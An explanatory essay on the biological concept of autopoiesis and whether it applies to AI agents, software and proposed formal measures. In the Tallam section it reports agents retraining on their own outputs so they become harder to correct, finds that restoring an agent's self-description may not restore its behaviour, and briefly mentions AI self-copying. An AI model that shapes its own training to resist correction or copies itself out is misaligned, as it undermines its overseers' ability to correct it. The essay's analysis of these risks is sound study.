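# What "autopoietic" means when said of autonomous AI, and whether it clarifies their autonomy

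## What the word was coined to describe

Autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making", is a term from theoretical biology. Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, introduced it in the early 1970s to describe how a living cell makes the parts that make it. Writers now also apply the adjective "autopoietic" to software, AI agents and imagined machine economies, often without making clear whether they mean that a system builds its own parts, only keeps itself running, or works without anyone directing it. These claims require different evidence. The biological meaning is the oldest and strictest, so the others can be judged against it.

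### The question behind the word

In 1960 Maturana returned to Chile and began teaching general biology to medical students in Santiago. The students wanted to know what property living things had when life began and have kept ever since. He recalls in the introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) that he had no answer. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living thing was.

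In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, Randall Beer calls this kind of list the characteristics answer to the question of what life is. The other usual answer, the components answer, lists the molecules of living things and the reactions they undergo. It too has a weakness. The embryologist Paul Weiss pointed out in 1963 that a random bag of the right compounds is still not a cell. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) place Weiss with Maturana and Varela in a tradition of theorists who tried to distinguish living things by how their parts relate to one another.

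Maturana spent several years looking for the right terms for his version of that idea. He contrasted "self-referred" systems, which one can describe only by reference to themselves, with "allo-referred" ones, which one can describe only by reference to some context. In 1969 he spoke of living systems as unities that owe their existence to the circular production of their own components, and for a while "circular organization" was the working phrase. Neither he nor Varela, his younger colleague, was happy with it. The replacement came out of a conversation about an essay by a friend, José Bulnes, on Don Quixote's choice between the path of arms (*praxis*, or action) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, or creation). Maturana added "auto" to *poiesis*, and liked the result partly because it was "a word without a history".

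Maturana and Varela set out the idea in *De Máquinas y Seres Vivos* ("On Machines and Living Beings"), an essay published in Chile in 1972. The 1980 English edition also included an earlier essay by Maturana on cognition. The machines in the Chilean title are living things. Maturana and Varela called them machines because they thought an explanation of life needs neither a vital force nor a purpose, only the relations among physical parts.

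### How a cell makes itself

A bacterium is the simplest full example. Nutrients such as sugars enter through its membrane, a thin film of fatty molecules (lipids) and proteins that lets only some substances through. Inside, enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular reactions, break the nutrients down and build new molecules from the pieces. These reactions make up the cell's metabolism. Their products include new enzymes, which replace the ones that wear out, and new lipids, which become part of the membrane and maintain it. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close together. Without it, they would drift into the surrounding water and the reactions would stop.

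A cell's metabolism makes the membrane that the metabolism depends on. This process has no first step, so a description of it can start with either the enzymes or the lipids.

Maturana and Varela sort the processes in this circle into three kinds of relation. Relations of constitution determine which molecules lie next to which, and so where the cell's edges are. Relations of specification determine which molecules the cell makes, mostly through DNA and enzymes. Relations of order determine the sequence and speed of the reactions, and here the small molecules of metabolism matter most, since many of them slow down or speed up the enzymes. They warn that the division is an observer's convenience, because all three go on everywhere in the cell at once. DNA has no privileged place in the scheme, since the proteins it helps to specify also help to produce it. Maturana and Varela also object to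 saying that DNA "codes" for anything, because they think biologists have projected the idea of coding from human design onto the cell. They consider it misleading to compare a genome to a computer program.

Their formal definition generalises from the cell. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce components, and those components must do two things:

- Production: by interacting with one another, the components continuously regenerate the same network of processes that produced them. In the bacterium, metabolism makes enzymes and the enzymes carry on the metabolism.
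- Boundary: the components also make the network a distinct thing in the space where they exist, by fixing how far it extends. In the bacterium, lipids that the metabolism has made form the membrane.

The boundary condition excludes a lot. Autocatalytic chemical reactions, for example, look circular because their products speed up the reaction that makes them. But when such a reaction happens in a flask, the flask keeps the mixture in one place, and the reaction did not make the flask. For that reason Maturana and Varela do not count autocatalysis as autopoiesis. In 1974 they and a colleague, Ricardo Uribe, turned the definition into a key of six questions to ask about any candidate system.

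Maturana and Varela also held that a system either has autopoietic organisation or does not, and that an "intermediate" system exists only in somebody's description. They held that autopoiesis is necessary for life and that any physical system which has it is alive. A reader can accept their definition of autopoiesis without equating it with life. But under their theory, calling a data centre autopoietic in the full 1972 sense implies that it is alive, which few people who use the word of AI seem to intend.

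### Machines that make something else

The opposite of autopoietic is allopoietic, from the Greek for "other". An allopoietic machine produces something different from itself. Maturana and Varela give the example of a car. Many processes go on in a running car, but none of them makes its pistons or tyres, which were made by processes that play no part in how the car works.

An automated car factory can produce many cars with little human labour, but it is not autopoietic, because it does not produce itself. Other firms made its presses, welding robots and roof, and the cars it makes do not replace them. To be autopoietic, the factory would have to make its own presses, robots and walls, and keep replacing them as they wore out. More automation would not bring it any closer, because it would only change how the cars are made, and other firms would still make the factory's parts.

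The label depends partly on how an observer chooses to look at a system. A brewer can accurately describe yeast as a device for turning sugar into alcohol, even though each yeast cell is also continually making itself. Maturana and Varela explicitly allow that an autopoietic machine can serve as an allopoietic component of a larger system without any change to its own organisation. Whitaker (2003), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a compendium of the theory's vocabulary, adds that describing a system by such a role leaves open whether it is autopoietic. Whether an AI system is useful to its owners is therefore no evidence of whether it is autopoietic.

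### Organisation and structure

Over time, a cell replaces much of its material as enzymes break down and lipids leave the membrane. Maturana and Varela explain in what sense it is still the same cell by distinguishing organisation from structure. A system's organisation is the set of relations that makes it the kind of thing it is. Its structure is the actual parts, with all their properties, and the actual relations among them that realise the organisation at a given moment.

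Whitaker (1996), in *Introductory Tutorial*, repeats an everyday example from a later book by the two biologists. The organisation of the water-level control in a toilet cistern is the relation between something that detects the level and something that shuts off the inflow. Its structure is the plastic float and the metal valve. If a plumber replaced the plastic with wood, it would still be a toilet cistern. If the plumber removed the link between float and valve, all the parts would remain but they would no longer control the water level.

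A cell's structure can likewise change a great deal while its organisation stays constant. If the cell loses that organisation, it disintegrates into chemicals rather than becoming a different sort of cell.

The early texts do not always keep "organisation" and "structure" apart. In the 1980 introduction, Maturana concedes that the essay does not distinguish them with complete rigour, and Bich and Arnellos found that a 1972 article by Maturana and Varela uses "structure" for what they later called organisation. The settled usage matters for AI because it defines autopoiesis by relations, without mentioning carbon or DNA. Maturana and Varela say that the components can have any properties, as long as they can enter into the required relations. The definition therefore does not rule out a machine made of other materials, though it leaves open whether any such materials could form those relations.

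### Closed in one way, open in another

Autopoietic systems are often called "closed" in the sense that each process in the network depends on others in it and helps to sustain them. Varela (1997) describes this operational closure as a circular, interlinking process "whose primary effect is its own production". The word "closed" is confusing because energy and matter still flow through the system from outside, and a cell that took nothing in would soon die. The diagram of a cell that opens the 1980 book has arrows crossing the boundary, and according to the caption these arrows stand for the material openness the system needs. Bich and Arnellos describe the combination as organisational closure with structural openness.

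Closure changes how outside events affect a cell. Maturana and Varela say that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs, only disturbances for which they compensate. They mean that an outside event triggers a change in the cell, but the cell's own make-up determines which change occurs. Lactose feeds a bacterium that has the enzymes to take it up and digest it, but has almost no effect on one that lacks them. An observer can still record sugar going in and waste coming out, but that record makes the cell look like any other device with a supply and a product, because it omits the circle of production.

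Closure is also easy to mistake for other kinds of loop. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, trace eight related notions of closure, dating from 1952 to 2015, and complain that people frequently conflate organisational closure with feedback loops, recursive algorithms and self-organisation. Operational closure requires a loop that includes the processes that keep the system in existence. A thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again, but this feedback loop regulates the room without making or repairing the thermostat. Similarly, a recursive computer program, one that calls itself, repeats its own instructions without sustaining the machine that executes them.

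### Why reproduction is not part of the definition

Most lists of the features of life include reproduction, but Maturana and Varela deliberately leave it out. They argue that a distinct thing has to exist before it can reproduce, so reproduction cannot be what makes it distinct. A cell that never divides is autopoietic for as long as it keeps making its own parts. The argument extends naturally to a mule, which is autopoietic even though it will never have offspring.

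Maturana and Varela separate three processes that people often confuse. Replication is repeated production, as when a cell makes many molecules of one protein. Copying maps an object onto a different system so that the same pattern appears there. Self-reproduction happens when a system produces another of its kind through the same process by which it produces itself, as a dividing cell does, and only an autopoietic system can do it. A program that duplicates its own files onto a second computer has copied itself, since Maturana and Varela count an operation as copying even when the original performs it. Self-copying by an AI system may be alarming for other reasons, but it does not show self-production, because the computer that reads and writes the files already existed.

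### What "autonomy" meant, and Varela's wider class

In writing about AI, autonomy usually means behavioural autonomy, which is acting for some time without step-by-step human instruction. Maturana and Varela call an autopoietic machine autonomous because every change it undergoes is subordinate to maintaining its own organisation. They compare it to a device that holds some quantity steady, as a thermostat holds a temperature, except that a cell holds steady the organisation that makes it a cell. A bacterium short of food may switch to different enzymes, stop growing or form a spore, and each of these changes counts as the act of an autonomous system as long as the network of production survives it. This second sense is usually called constitutive autonomy, meaning that a system brings about and sustains its own existence as a distinct thing.

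A system can have much of one kind of autonomy and little or none of the other. A driverless car that crosses a continent unaided has much behavioural autonomy but, by the 1972 standard, no constitutive autonomy, because it does not produce itself. A bacterium in a laboratory dish has constitutive autonomy even though a technician controls its food, its temperature and when it dies. Constitutive autonomy also does not imply having aims. Maturana and Varela called living systems "purposeless" because they thought that purposes belonged to an observer's description. Later theorists disputed this view.

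At first the two biologists treated autonomy and autopoiesis as nearly the same thing. Varela distinguished them in his 1979 book, *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, whose main passages on the subject Whitaker reproduces. Varela used autonomy for the wider class of systems whose processes form a network, depending on one another for their generation and realisation, and make the system a recognisable unit in whatever domain they occupy. He called this organisational closure, though by 1997 he was writing "operational closure" and crediting the idea to the earlier book. Autopoiesis became one special case, in which the network achieves closure by producing its own components.

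He kept the special term narrow because people had begun to stretch it. Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics, does so in his preface to the 1980 volume, where he argues that many social institutions seem to meet the criteria and are therefore autopoietic, and therefore alive. Maturana and Varela had planned an appendix on society but dropped it because they could not agree on what it should contain. Varela held that autopoiesis refers to the production of components and to a boundary in something like physical space, and that both conditions fit animal societies and human institutions badly.

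A parliament shows what Varela meant. Its rules govern how members choose a speaker, the speaker enforces the rules, and the members sometimes vote to amend them. This circle may well amount to closure. But a parliament does not produce its members the way a cell produces enzymes, and it has no membrane. One could call it autopoietic only by using "produce" and "boundary" more loosely, and then the word would no longer pick out what is peculiar to cells. Varela preferred to call such systems "autonomous" and keep the exact meaning of "autopoietic". For an AI system, evidence that its processes sustain one another supports a claim of closure, but a claim of autopoiesis also needs evidence that the system produces its components.

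### The layers of a language-model agent

One has to decide what an AI system consists of before asking whether the definition fits it. The usual candidate today is a language-model agent, a language model that software runs in a loop with memory, tools and network access. It has five layers.

The stored weights are a large file of numbers that training has adjusted so that the model produces useful text. The surrounding software controls what text goes into the model and what happens to its output. The memory holds the record of the current task and any notes or files kept between tasks. All of these depend on the hardware, which consists of the processors, storage and network equipment of a data centre or, for a small model, a single computer. The power supply provides the electricity, and usually the cooling, that the hardware needs to keep running.

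In each turn of the loop, the software assembles a passage of text from its standing instructions, the user's task and the record so far. The hardware runs that passage through the weights and generates new text. If the new text includes a request to use a tool, such as running a program or fetching a web page, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the task is finished or someone interrupts it.

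This is certainly circular, since each output becomes part of the next input, but those outputs are text. Ordinarily, the agent rewrites its memory but not its weights, and its chips and electricity come from elsewhere. An agent with wider permissions may also edit the surrounding software or start a training run that produces new weights. What the system produces can therefore differ at each of the five layers, and anyone who calls such an agent self-producing needs to say which layer they mean.

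## Finding out which meaning is intended

Suppose a company advertises its coding agent as autopoietic. It may mean that the agent rewrites some of its own software, that it restarts itself after a crash, that engineers train each new version on text the previous one wrote, or only that it seldom asks for help. Nobody can check the claim without knowing which of these the company has in mind. Four questions usually bring it out:

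- What does the system produce?
- What does the producing?
- What boundary separates the system from its surroundings?
- What observation would show that the claim is false?

For a bacterium, the first three answers are its components, its metabolism and its membrane. The claim would be false of anything whose parts came from elsewhere. It is false of a virus, because a host cell makes the virus's proteins and copies its genes.

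An observation that would show the claim to be false is worth asking for, because a claim can sound concrete and still rule nothing out. For example, "The agent continuously produces its own context" is true of any program that keeps a log and reads it back.

### Communications that produce communications

The best-known use of the word outside biology comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He took autopoiesis from Maturana and Varela and argued that a society is a system of communications rather than of people. For example, a newspaper reports that a minister misspent public money, the minister issues a denial, and an opposition member quotes the denial in parliament. Each communication responds to an earlier one and can be responded to in turn. *From intelligence to autopoiesis* (Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher, 2025) explains Luhmann's theory and applies it to language models.

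The journalist and the minister have to think before they write, but in this theory their thoughts belong to society's environment, since only their words can appear in a newspaper. Luhmann treated each mind as a closed system too, in which thoughts lead to further thoughts. He called the lasting dependence between two such systems "structural coupling", and he held that language couples minds to society, so that each can influence the other without any thought passing between them.

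In this system, then, communications produce further communications. The boundary is the difference between communication and everything else, not a boundary in physical space. It is much harder to name an observation that would refute the theory. If a power cut silences the newspaper, a follower of Luhmann can say that the environment has disturbed society. If the scandal began with one journalist's hunch, the hunch was also part of the environment until somebody communicated it. The theory describes societies, and one can ask whether its descriptions are useful, but it makes few predictions that could fail.

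It also doesn't directly imply that AI systems produce themselves. Zönnchen and colleagues class a data centre or a running neural network as allopoietic, because people construct it, it relies on outside inputs, and it cannot reproduce its own components. They also name scholars who disagree. Reichel (2011) described technology as a closed system governed by the distinction between what works and what fails, and Watson and Romic (2024) described ChatGPT as an autopoietic subsystem of technology. The disagreement is partly about what the system is. Reichel's "technology" continues by repeatedly applying the works-or-fails distinction, and is neither physical nor social. One could accept that description and still agree that no data centre makes its own processors, so Reichel's account is not evidence that one does.

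De Stefano (2025) argues in *Autopoiesis Without Life?* that machine learning remains allopoietic because it makes outputs for external use and depends on human goals, data and infrastructure. But he also argues that generative models take part in social communication as Luhmann understood it, and that they disturb the process by which communications lead to more communications. He calls the results "quasi-autopoietic effects". This might happen if a model drafts a product review, customers reply to it, other websites quote the replies, and a developer later collects all this text to train another model. This is a real loop, but it consists of text passing through society.

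De Stefano's claim about disturbance is also easier to test than Luhmann's general theory. A researcher could compare similar online forums with and without generated posts. If people took up the same topics, replied at the same rate and cited the same things in both, that would be evidence against the claim. Neither result would show whether the model maintains itself.

### Software that manages itself

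Engineers took up autopoiesis because large software systems had become hard to maintain, while cells organise and repair themselves. In *Towards Autopoietic Computing*, Briscoe and Dini (2010) asked what computing would look like if it worked on the cell's principles. They began from the original definition, with both its production and its boundary conditions, and arrived at something stranger than ordinary software with good error handling.

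Their account draws mainly on work by Letelier and colleagues. If outside events can only disturb an autopoietic system, not instruct it, then nobody can program it in the usual way. One would instead have to place it in some medium and let it live there. Repeated disturbances would leave lasting changes in its structure until that structure matched regular patterns in its surroundings. A user would then decide which moments in the system's history to read as the answer to a problem. However, the system may pick up patterns that don't interest the user. Letelier and colleagues suggest using brute force, starting many systems with different structures in the hope that some capture something useful.

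Briscoe and Dini also make their own proposal, based on networks of simple automata, which are machines that move between a limited number of states. A change of state in one automaton triggers changes in the others coupled to it. They say it does not matter whether the automata run on one processor or on many computers across the internet. By this point they no longer require the system to make its hardware, and they have not said what would replace the cell's membrane. They describe the paper as conceptual and concede that many, perhaps most, of its claims remain unproven. The proposal is a research programme, so there is no working system whose behaviour could confirm or refute it.

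Later designs are more concrete. The computer scientist Rao Mikkilineni uses "autopoietic machine" for software that holds a specification of a whole application and uses it to deploy, monitor and repair the application's parts on cloud computers. Suppose software of this kind runs an online shop and the payment program crashes. A supervising program detects that payments have stopped and starts a stored copy of the payment program on another rented computer.

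The supervisor has produced a new running copy of the payment program, but engineers wrote the stored copy and the specification, and a cloud company supplied the computer. The boundary is the list of parts in the specification. An engineer could test the claim by stopping various programs, including the supervisor, and seeing whether the shop recovers without help. A more demanding test would be to delete the stored copies and see whether the system can write replacements. Software that recovers from crashes but not from the loss of its stored programs maintains itself without producing its own components. Such software may be what the shop's owner wants, and "self-repairing" describes it well enough.

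### Agents that reshape their own later versions

A supervisor that restores a stored program aims to put things back as they were. Some agents also change what they will do next. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides what can change in an agent into five layers:

- Pretraining: the first, long round of training, which gives the model its basic abilities.
- Post-training alignment: later training that shapes its habits and refusals.
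- Self-narrative: a text file describing the agent's character, which the software loads into each interaction.
- Memory: what the agent has stored, and how it decides what to store.
- Weight modification: retraining to which the agent's own behaviour contributes.

All of these are software or data. The scheme leaves out the hardware and the power supply.

Tallam models the agent's state at each step as depending on its previous state, the task, feedback from its surroundings and its own last action. An edit to the character file can therefore alter the agent's later answers, which in turn alter what it stores in memory. Tallam reserves the term "autopoietic closure" for a deeper loop, in which the agent's outputs become part of the data that reshapes its own later "substrate", meaning the model's weights rather than the chips.

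An agent would reach this point if, for example, it answered a thousand customers, picked the answers it rated highest and started a training run on them. The new version would write more answers like those, and the agent would pick its next training examples from them. Tallam worries that such an agent could become more consistent with itself but harder for outside events to correct.

This condition is clear and testable. An experimenter could train two copies of an agent, one with its own outputs in the training data and one without, and compare their later behaviour. If the two behaved alike, the outputs would not have reshaped anything that mattered. In this loop, the training program produces a new set of weights, using the agent's outputs as one input and running on hardware that the agent did not make. The definition does not mention a boundary.

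Tallam's own experiments concern a shallower loop. In one, GPT-4.1 mini gave advice on five risky business decisions, such as whether to approve a vendor contract, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for how concise and decisive they were. With a cautious character file, the score was 2.0. Tallam then changed the file to favour quick, confident answers and let the agent build up memories from users who rewarded speed, and the score rose to 7.0. When Tallam restored the cautious file but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 0.68.

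A second, small experiment gave ten tasks to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and measured how far their answers had moved in meaning from the originals. After Tallam restored the original description, the distance was still, on average, nearly 80 per cent of what it had been before the restoration, for both models. But Tallam supplied the memory in this experiment, a set of 50 technical questions and answers, rather than having the models write it. Tallam also warns that any extra text placed before a model might shift its answers by a similar amount. The two experiments suggest that restoring an agent's description of itself may not restore its behaviour, which matters to anyone who relies on that description for oversight. Neither experiment changed any weights, so neither is an example of autopoietic closure as Tallam defines it.

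### A program that keeps updating its own state

In *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, Connor and Defant (2026) present Minary, a mathematical procedure for combining judgements, as a candidate for the first formally provable autopoietic building block for software. Connor's company, Autopoetic, supported the work, and the procedure is patent-pending.

Minary has a fixed group of evaluators, or "perspectives", each with a competency between 0 and 1 on each of several topics. In every round, chance selects a few topics and a signal, also between 0 and 1, for each of them. The procedure then does the following:

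1. Each evaluator subtracts its competency from the signal on each selected topic and adds a stored correction, which starts at zero.
2. Each evaluator averages its results over the selected topics.
3. The procedure adds up these averages to get a consensus, and it also works out how far each evaluator's average lies from the group's.
4. It blends a small part of that gap, 2 per cent in the examples, into the evaluator's stored corrections for those topics.

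One of Connor and Defant's examples has five evaluators and three selected topics: brand voice, modern art and physics. An evaluator called The True Artist has competencies of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.50, which average 0.55. The average for the whole group is about 0.583, and the three signals average 0.313. The Artist's averaged response is therefore 0.313 − 0.55 = −0.237, and the group's is 0.313 − 0.583 = −0.270. The group's response minus the Artist's is −0.033. The signal contributes the same 0.313 to both, so it cancels, leaving 0.55 − 0.583. Different signals would have changed the consensus but not this gap, so the stored corrections would have been the same.

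Connor and Defant base their argument on this cancellation. They conclude that the system produces itself because the corrections change over time and the outside signal does not affect them. The consensus does depend on the signal, so the system is also open to its environment.

The algebra is right for the case described, in which every evaluator receives the same signal and subtracts a fixed number from it. If two evaluators received different readings, the readings would not cancel. The larger problem is the step from "the signal has no effect" to "the system produces itself". By the same argument, a digital clock whose display brightens in the dark would be autopoietic, because it responds to its environment but works out each new time from the previous one, unaffected by the light in the room.

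The corrections also depend on things they do not make. Connor and Defant prove that the corrections settle into a stable statistical pattern, whose average values follow from the competencies. If all the evaluators had identical competencies, the corrections would stay at zero. The evaluators, their competencies and the updating rule are all given in advance, and the corrections never rebuild any of them, though Maturana and Varela's definition would require this. Connor and Defant grant that the corrections follow from the competencies, but answer that the competencies will usually be unknown in practice and that the corrections are what represents the identity of the whole.

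They also anticipate the objection that updating numbers is not like making proteins. They argue that states in a computer play the part that enzymes and membranes play in a cell. In their view, requiring a program to produce its own code or hardware would "define computational autopoiesis out of existence", because no running process makes its own substrate. This reply assumes that computational autopoiesis must exist, but a reader could equally conclude that existing programs are not autopoietic. Some programs can also partly meet the demand for code, since an agent with permission to edit its own software produces some of it.

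### A ratio of complexities

The uses so far treat autopoiesis as something a system has or lacks. Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, make it a matter of degree and give it a number:

A = C(system) / C(environment)

Here A is the degree of autopoiesis and C is complexity. A score above one means the system is more complex than the part of the world that affects it. The measure was inspired by British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) illustrates the law with an industrial robot that has to install four types of screw. The robot must be able to tell at least four situations apart and act differently in each.

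To compute complexity, one first records behaviour as a string of symbols, such as 1 for each second in which a lamp is on and 0 for each second in which it is off. The next step is to find the string's entropy, a measure of how evenly the symbols occur:

E = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each symbol in the string, and Σ means adding up the results for all the symbols. With two symbols, E is 0 if only one of them ever occurs and 1 if they occur equally often. For a larger set of symbols, Fernández and colleagues divide by the logarithm of their number, so that the maximum is still 1. They call E emergence and define self-organisation as S = 1 − E. Complexity is then the product of the two, scaled so that it also has a maximum of 1:

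C = 4 × E × S

A string has the greatest complexity when E and S are both 0.5. A lamp that is always on has zero complexity, and so does one that switches between on and off at random with equal probability.

A lamp that repeats the pattern 0001 is on for one second in four. Its entropy is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25), or about 0.811, so S is about 0.189 and C is about 4 × 0.811 × 0.189, or 0.61. If the lamp's environment is the street outside, where a car passes in 40 per cent of seconds, the street's entropy is about 0.971, so its complexity is about 0.113. The lamp's score is then 0.61 / 0.113, or roughly 5.4.

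The calculation behind the lamp's score of 5.4 includes nothing about who made the lamp or who replaces its bulb. The score can also change while the lamp stays the same. If traffic thinned until a car passed in only 10 per cent of seconds, the street's complexity would rise to almost 1 and the lamp's score would fall to 0.61. If an observer read the lamp's record in blocks of four seconds, every block would be 0001, so the lamp's entropy would be zero, and so would its complexity and score.

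A high score does not even show that a system's behaviour comes from within. Suppose someone tosses two coins every second, and a circuit turns the lamp on only when both land heads. The lamp is again on about a quarter of the time, so its complexity is still about 0.61. Each coin lands heads half the time, so the environment has an entropy of 1 and a complexity of 0. Dividing the lamp's complexity by the environment's gives an infinite score, which Fernández and colleagues count as the maximum, although the coins determine every flash. Yet they also require the score to be zero when the environment produces all of the system's information.

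Fernández and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They say their measure of self-organisation does not distinguish order that a system produces from order that its environment imposes. They compare it to temperature, which one can measure without knowing whether the heat came from inside or outside. That is reasonable for a measure of order. But their score for autopoiesis is built from the same quantity, and autopoiesis depends on where the order comes from. They introduce the idea by contrasting a bacterium, which can make another bacterium, with a virus, which needs a host cell. Their formula has no term for this difference in what does the producing.

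Their simulations used networks of nodes that switch between 0 and 1 according to lookup tables. They attached networks of 32 nodes to environments of 96 nodes and found average scores between 0.39 and 3.41, depending on how many connections the nodes had. The connections and lookup tables stayed fixed throughout each run, so even the highest-scoring networks never made or replaced a component.

The ratio may still help engineers design controllers. Gershenson reports that traffic lights which adjust to nearby cars score above one at almost every traffic density, and that they fall furthest short of the theoretical optimum at the densities where they score below one. But a score above one does not mean the lights can do without the city that installs and powers them, and Gershenson himself says that a given score does not make a system independent of its environment.

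### Whether a concept may be generalised

The usual objection to all these meanings is that they keep the circularity of autopoiesis but drop the production of components, on which Varela based his 1979 distinction between autopoiesis and autonomy. Bich and Arnellos raise a related objection to reading autopoiesis in Ashby's terms, arguing that the two frameworks address different issues and often rest on incompatible assumptions. They were criticizing another paper, *Life After Ashby*, but their point also bears on the complexity ratio, because Ashby's law concerns how a controller copes with its surroundings, whoever built it, while autopoiesis was supposed to explain how a distinct thing that can cope comes to exist.

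Gershenson replies that the concept has become more general. In his view, a system can produce its own organisation, measured through information and complexity, without producing its physical components. He defends this on practical grounds, arguing that a more abstract idea of life lets researchers study the properties of living things outside biology and build some of them into technology.

A writer may extend "autopoietic" to new cases by stating the new conditions for using it. People once spoke of memory only in connection with minds, but "computer memory" now misleads nobody because engineers can say exactly what it has to do. Tallam states the new conditions for "autopoietic" in a sentence, and Fernández and colleagues give a formula. Briscoe and Dini leave the conditions for future work. Connor and Defant state theirs, but they also say that Minary satisfies the original criteria,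 a separate claim that their new conditions cannot support.

When the conditions for calling a system "autopoietic" change, conclusions that depended on the old conditions no longer follow. Maturana and Varela argued that a system which makes its own components and boundary is autonomous and alive. A traffic light with a complexity ratio of two meets a different condition, so calling it autonomous requires a different argument. Gershenson openly accepts some of this revision. Unlike Maturana and Varela, he allows for degrees, and he speaks of cities becoming "more living". Marketers are seldom so careful. If a company defines "autopoietic" as restarting after a crash and then says that its product no longer needs people, it needs separate evidence for the second claim.

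The table lists the answers to the four questions for each meaning. It leaves out Jessica Taylor's economic meaning, which depends on what machines would still need from people.

| Meaning | What does it produce? | What does the producing? | What is the boundary? | What would show the claim false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living cell (Maturana and Varela) | Enzymes, membrane lipids and other components | The cell's metabolism | A membrane that the cell makes | The components or the membrane come from elsewhere |
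| Communication (Luhmann) | Further communications | Earlier communications | The difference between communication and everything else | Hard to name, since the theory assigns outside causes to the environment |
| Disturbance of communication by AI (De Stefano) | Changes in how communications lead to others | Generative models taking part in society | Society's boundary, not the model's | Communication goes on in the same way with and without generated text |
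| Autopoietic computing (Briscoe and Dini) | Not yet specified | A network of coupled automata | Not yet specified | Nothing yet, because there is no working system |
| Self-managing software | New running copies of stored programs | A supervising program, on computers that others supply | The list of parts in a specification | The application does not recover from a crash without human help |
| Autopoietic closure (Tallam) | New weights | A training process that uses the agent's outputs | Not stated | Leaving out the agent's own outputs makes no difference to its later behaviour |
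| Minary (Connor and Defant) | Stored corrections | A fixed updating rule and fixed evaluators | The shared identity that the corrections are said to represent | The outside signal affects the corrections |
| Complexity ratio (Fernández and colleagues) | Patterns of behaviour | Left open by the calculation | The observer's division between system and environment | The ratio is one or less, which tests relative complexity only |

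## Putting the original six questions to an AI system

*Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) gives six questions for deciding whether something is autopoietic in the original, biological sense, so a reader can check such a claim about an AI system one step at a time. The paper also presents a computer model of a very simple cell.

The questions come in a fixed order, and a "no" to any of them ends the inquiry. Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, considers them the most concise statement of the criteria in the core literature. He adds that they are not especially clear, because they rely on terms that Maturana and Varela had defined earlier. A "unity" is anything an observer has picked out from its background, and its "components" are the parts that make it up. In plain words, the questions are:

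1. Does the thing have a boundary that one can find by interacting with it? The answer is yes if one can tell where the thing stops and its surroundings begin.
2. Does it consist of parts? The answer is yes if one can describe them. Something without describable parts cannot be making its parts.
3. Do the parts act on and change one another in ways that follow from their properties? The answer is yes for a mechanism but no for a crystal, which is defined by where its parts lie and not by any process among them.
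4. Do the parts of the boundary hold it in place through their own relations? The answer is yes if they bond to or block one another, and no if the boundary is only a line that an observer has drawn.
5. Do the thing's own processes make the parts of the boundary? They may use older parts or raw material that comes in from outside.
6. Do its own processes make all the other parts too? The 1974 wording allows one exception. A part that nothing inside makes can still pass if it is permanent and is needed for making other parts. Every part must also help to produce others.

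A soap bubble fails at the fifth question. It has an edge and consists of molecules that act on one another and hold the film together, but nothing in the bubble makes soap, so it is not autopoietic.

### A cell made of particles on a grid

The 1974 model is a simulation on a rectangular grid. Each square is either empty or holds one of three kinds of particle: substrate, which is the raw material; catalysts, which turn substrate into something else and remain unchanged; and links, which are the building blocks of the membrane. At the start there are one or more catalysts, and substrate fills all the other squares.

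Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, writes the rules as chemical reactions, with K for catalyst, S for substrate, L for link and Lₙ for a chain of n links:

Production: K + 2S → K + L

Bonding: Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁

Decay: L → 2S

Two substrate particles on neighbouring squares beside a catalyst can combine into one link, which leaves an empty square that more substrate can move into. Each catalyst makes at most one link per time step. A link can bond with at most two others, at an angle of 90 degrees or more, so links form unbranched chains that sometimes close into a ring. At every step, each link has the same small chance of decaying, whether or not it belongs to a chain.

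The movement rules make the ring work as a membrane. Substrate can pass through a single layer of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot, and bonded links do not move. Substrate can therefore enter a closed ring, while the catalyst and the new links it makes stay inside.

In a run Battle describes, the catalyst made its first link at step 1, and the first bonds appeared by step 3. At step 8, the rule about angles prevented one link from bonding with the link just below it. The remaining links could not bond again and close the ring around the catalyst until a link had decayed, at step 16.

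A closed ring will soon break because its links keep decaying. But the catalyst makes new links inside the ring, and these drift at random. If one reaches the gap, it can bond with the links on either side and close the ring again. As De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau (2009) describe in *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence*, enclosing the catalyst allows the cell to repair itself, which in turn keeps the catalyst enclosed.

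A cell lasts only if repair keeps pace with decay. Varela, Maturana and Uribe found that no structure lasted unless each link's chance of decaying was below about 0.01 per step, and that a ring needs roughly ten links to have any space inside. At a chance of 0.01, the probability that a ten-link ring loses at least one link in a step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, so it breaks about once every ten steps. For a twenty-link ring the probability is about 18 per cent, or one break every five or six steps. Repair does not speed up to match, because it depends on a few particles happening to move to the right place, so decay limits how large a cell can grow.

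Even so, Varela, Maturana and Uribe count decay among the properties the model needs. If links never decayed, a closed ring would permanently enclose the catalyst, and no links would need replacing.

Battle measured how much the membrane affects what happens inside it, using a version of the simulation in which particles move freely instead of from square to square. Over 30 minutes, the simulation contained an average of 12.46 links with the bonding rule and 17.56 without it, when no membrane could form. The membrane reduces production by limiting how much substrate reaches the catalyst. In this version, the catalyst can make links without a membrane, but there is no enclosed cell for those links to repair.

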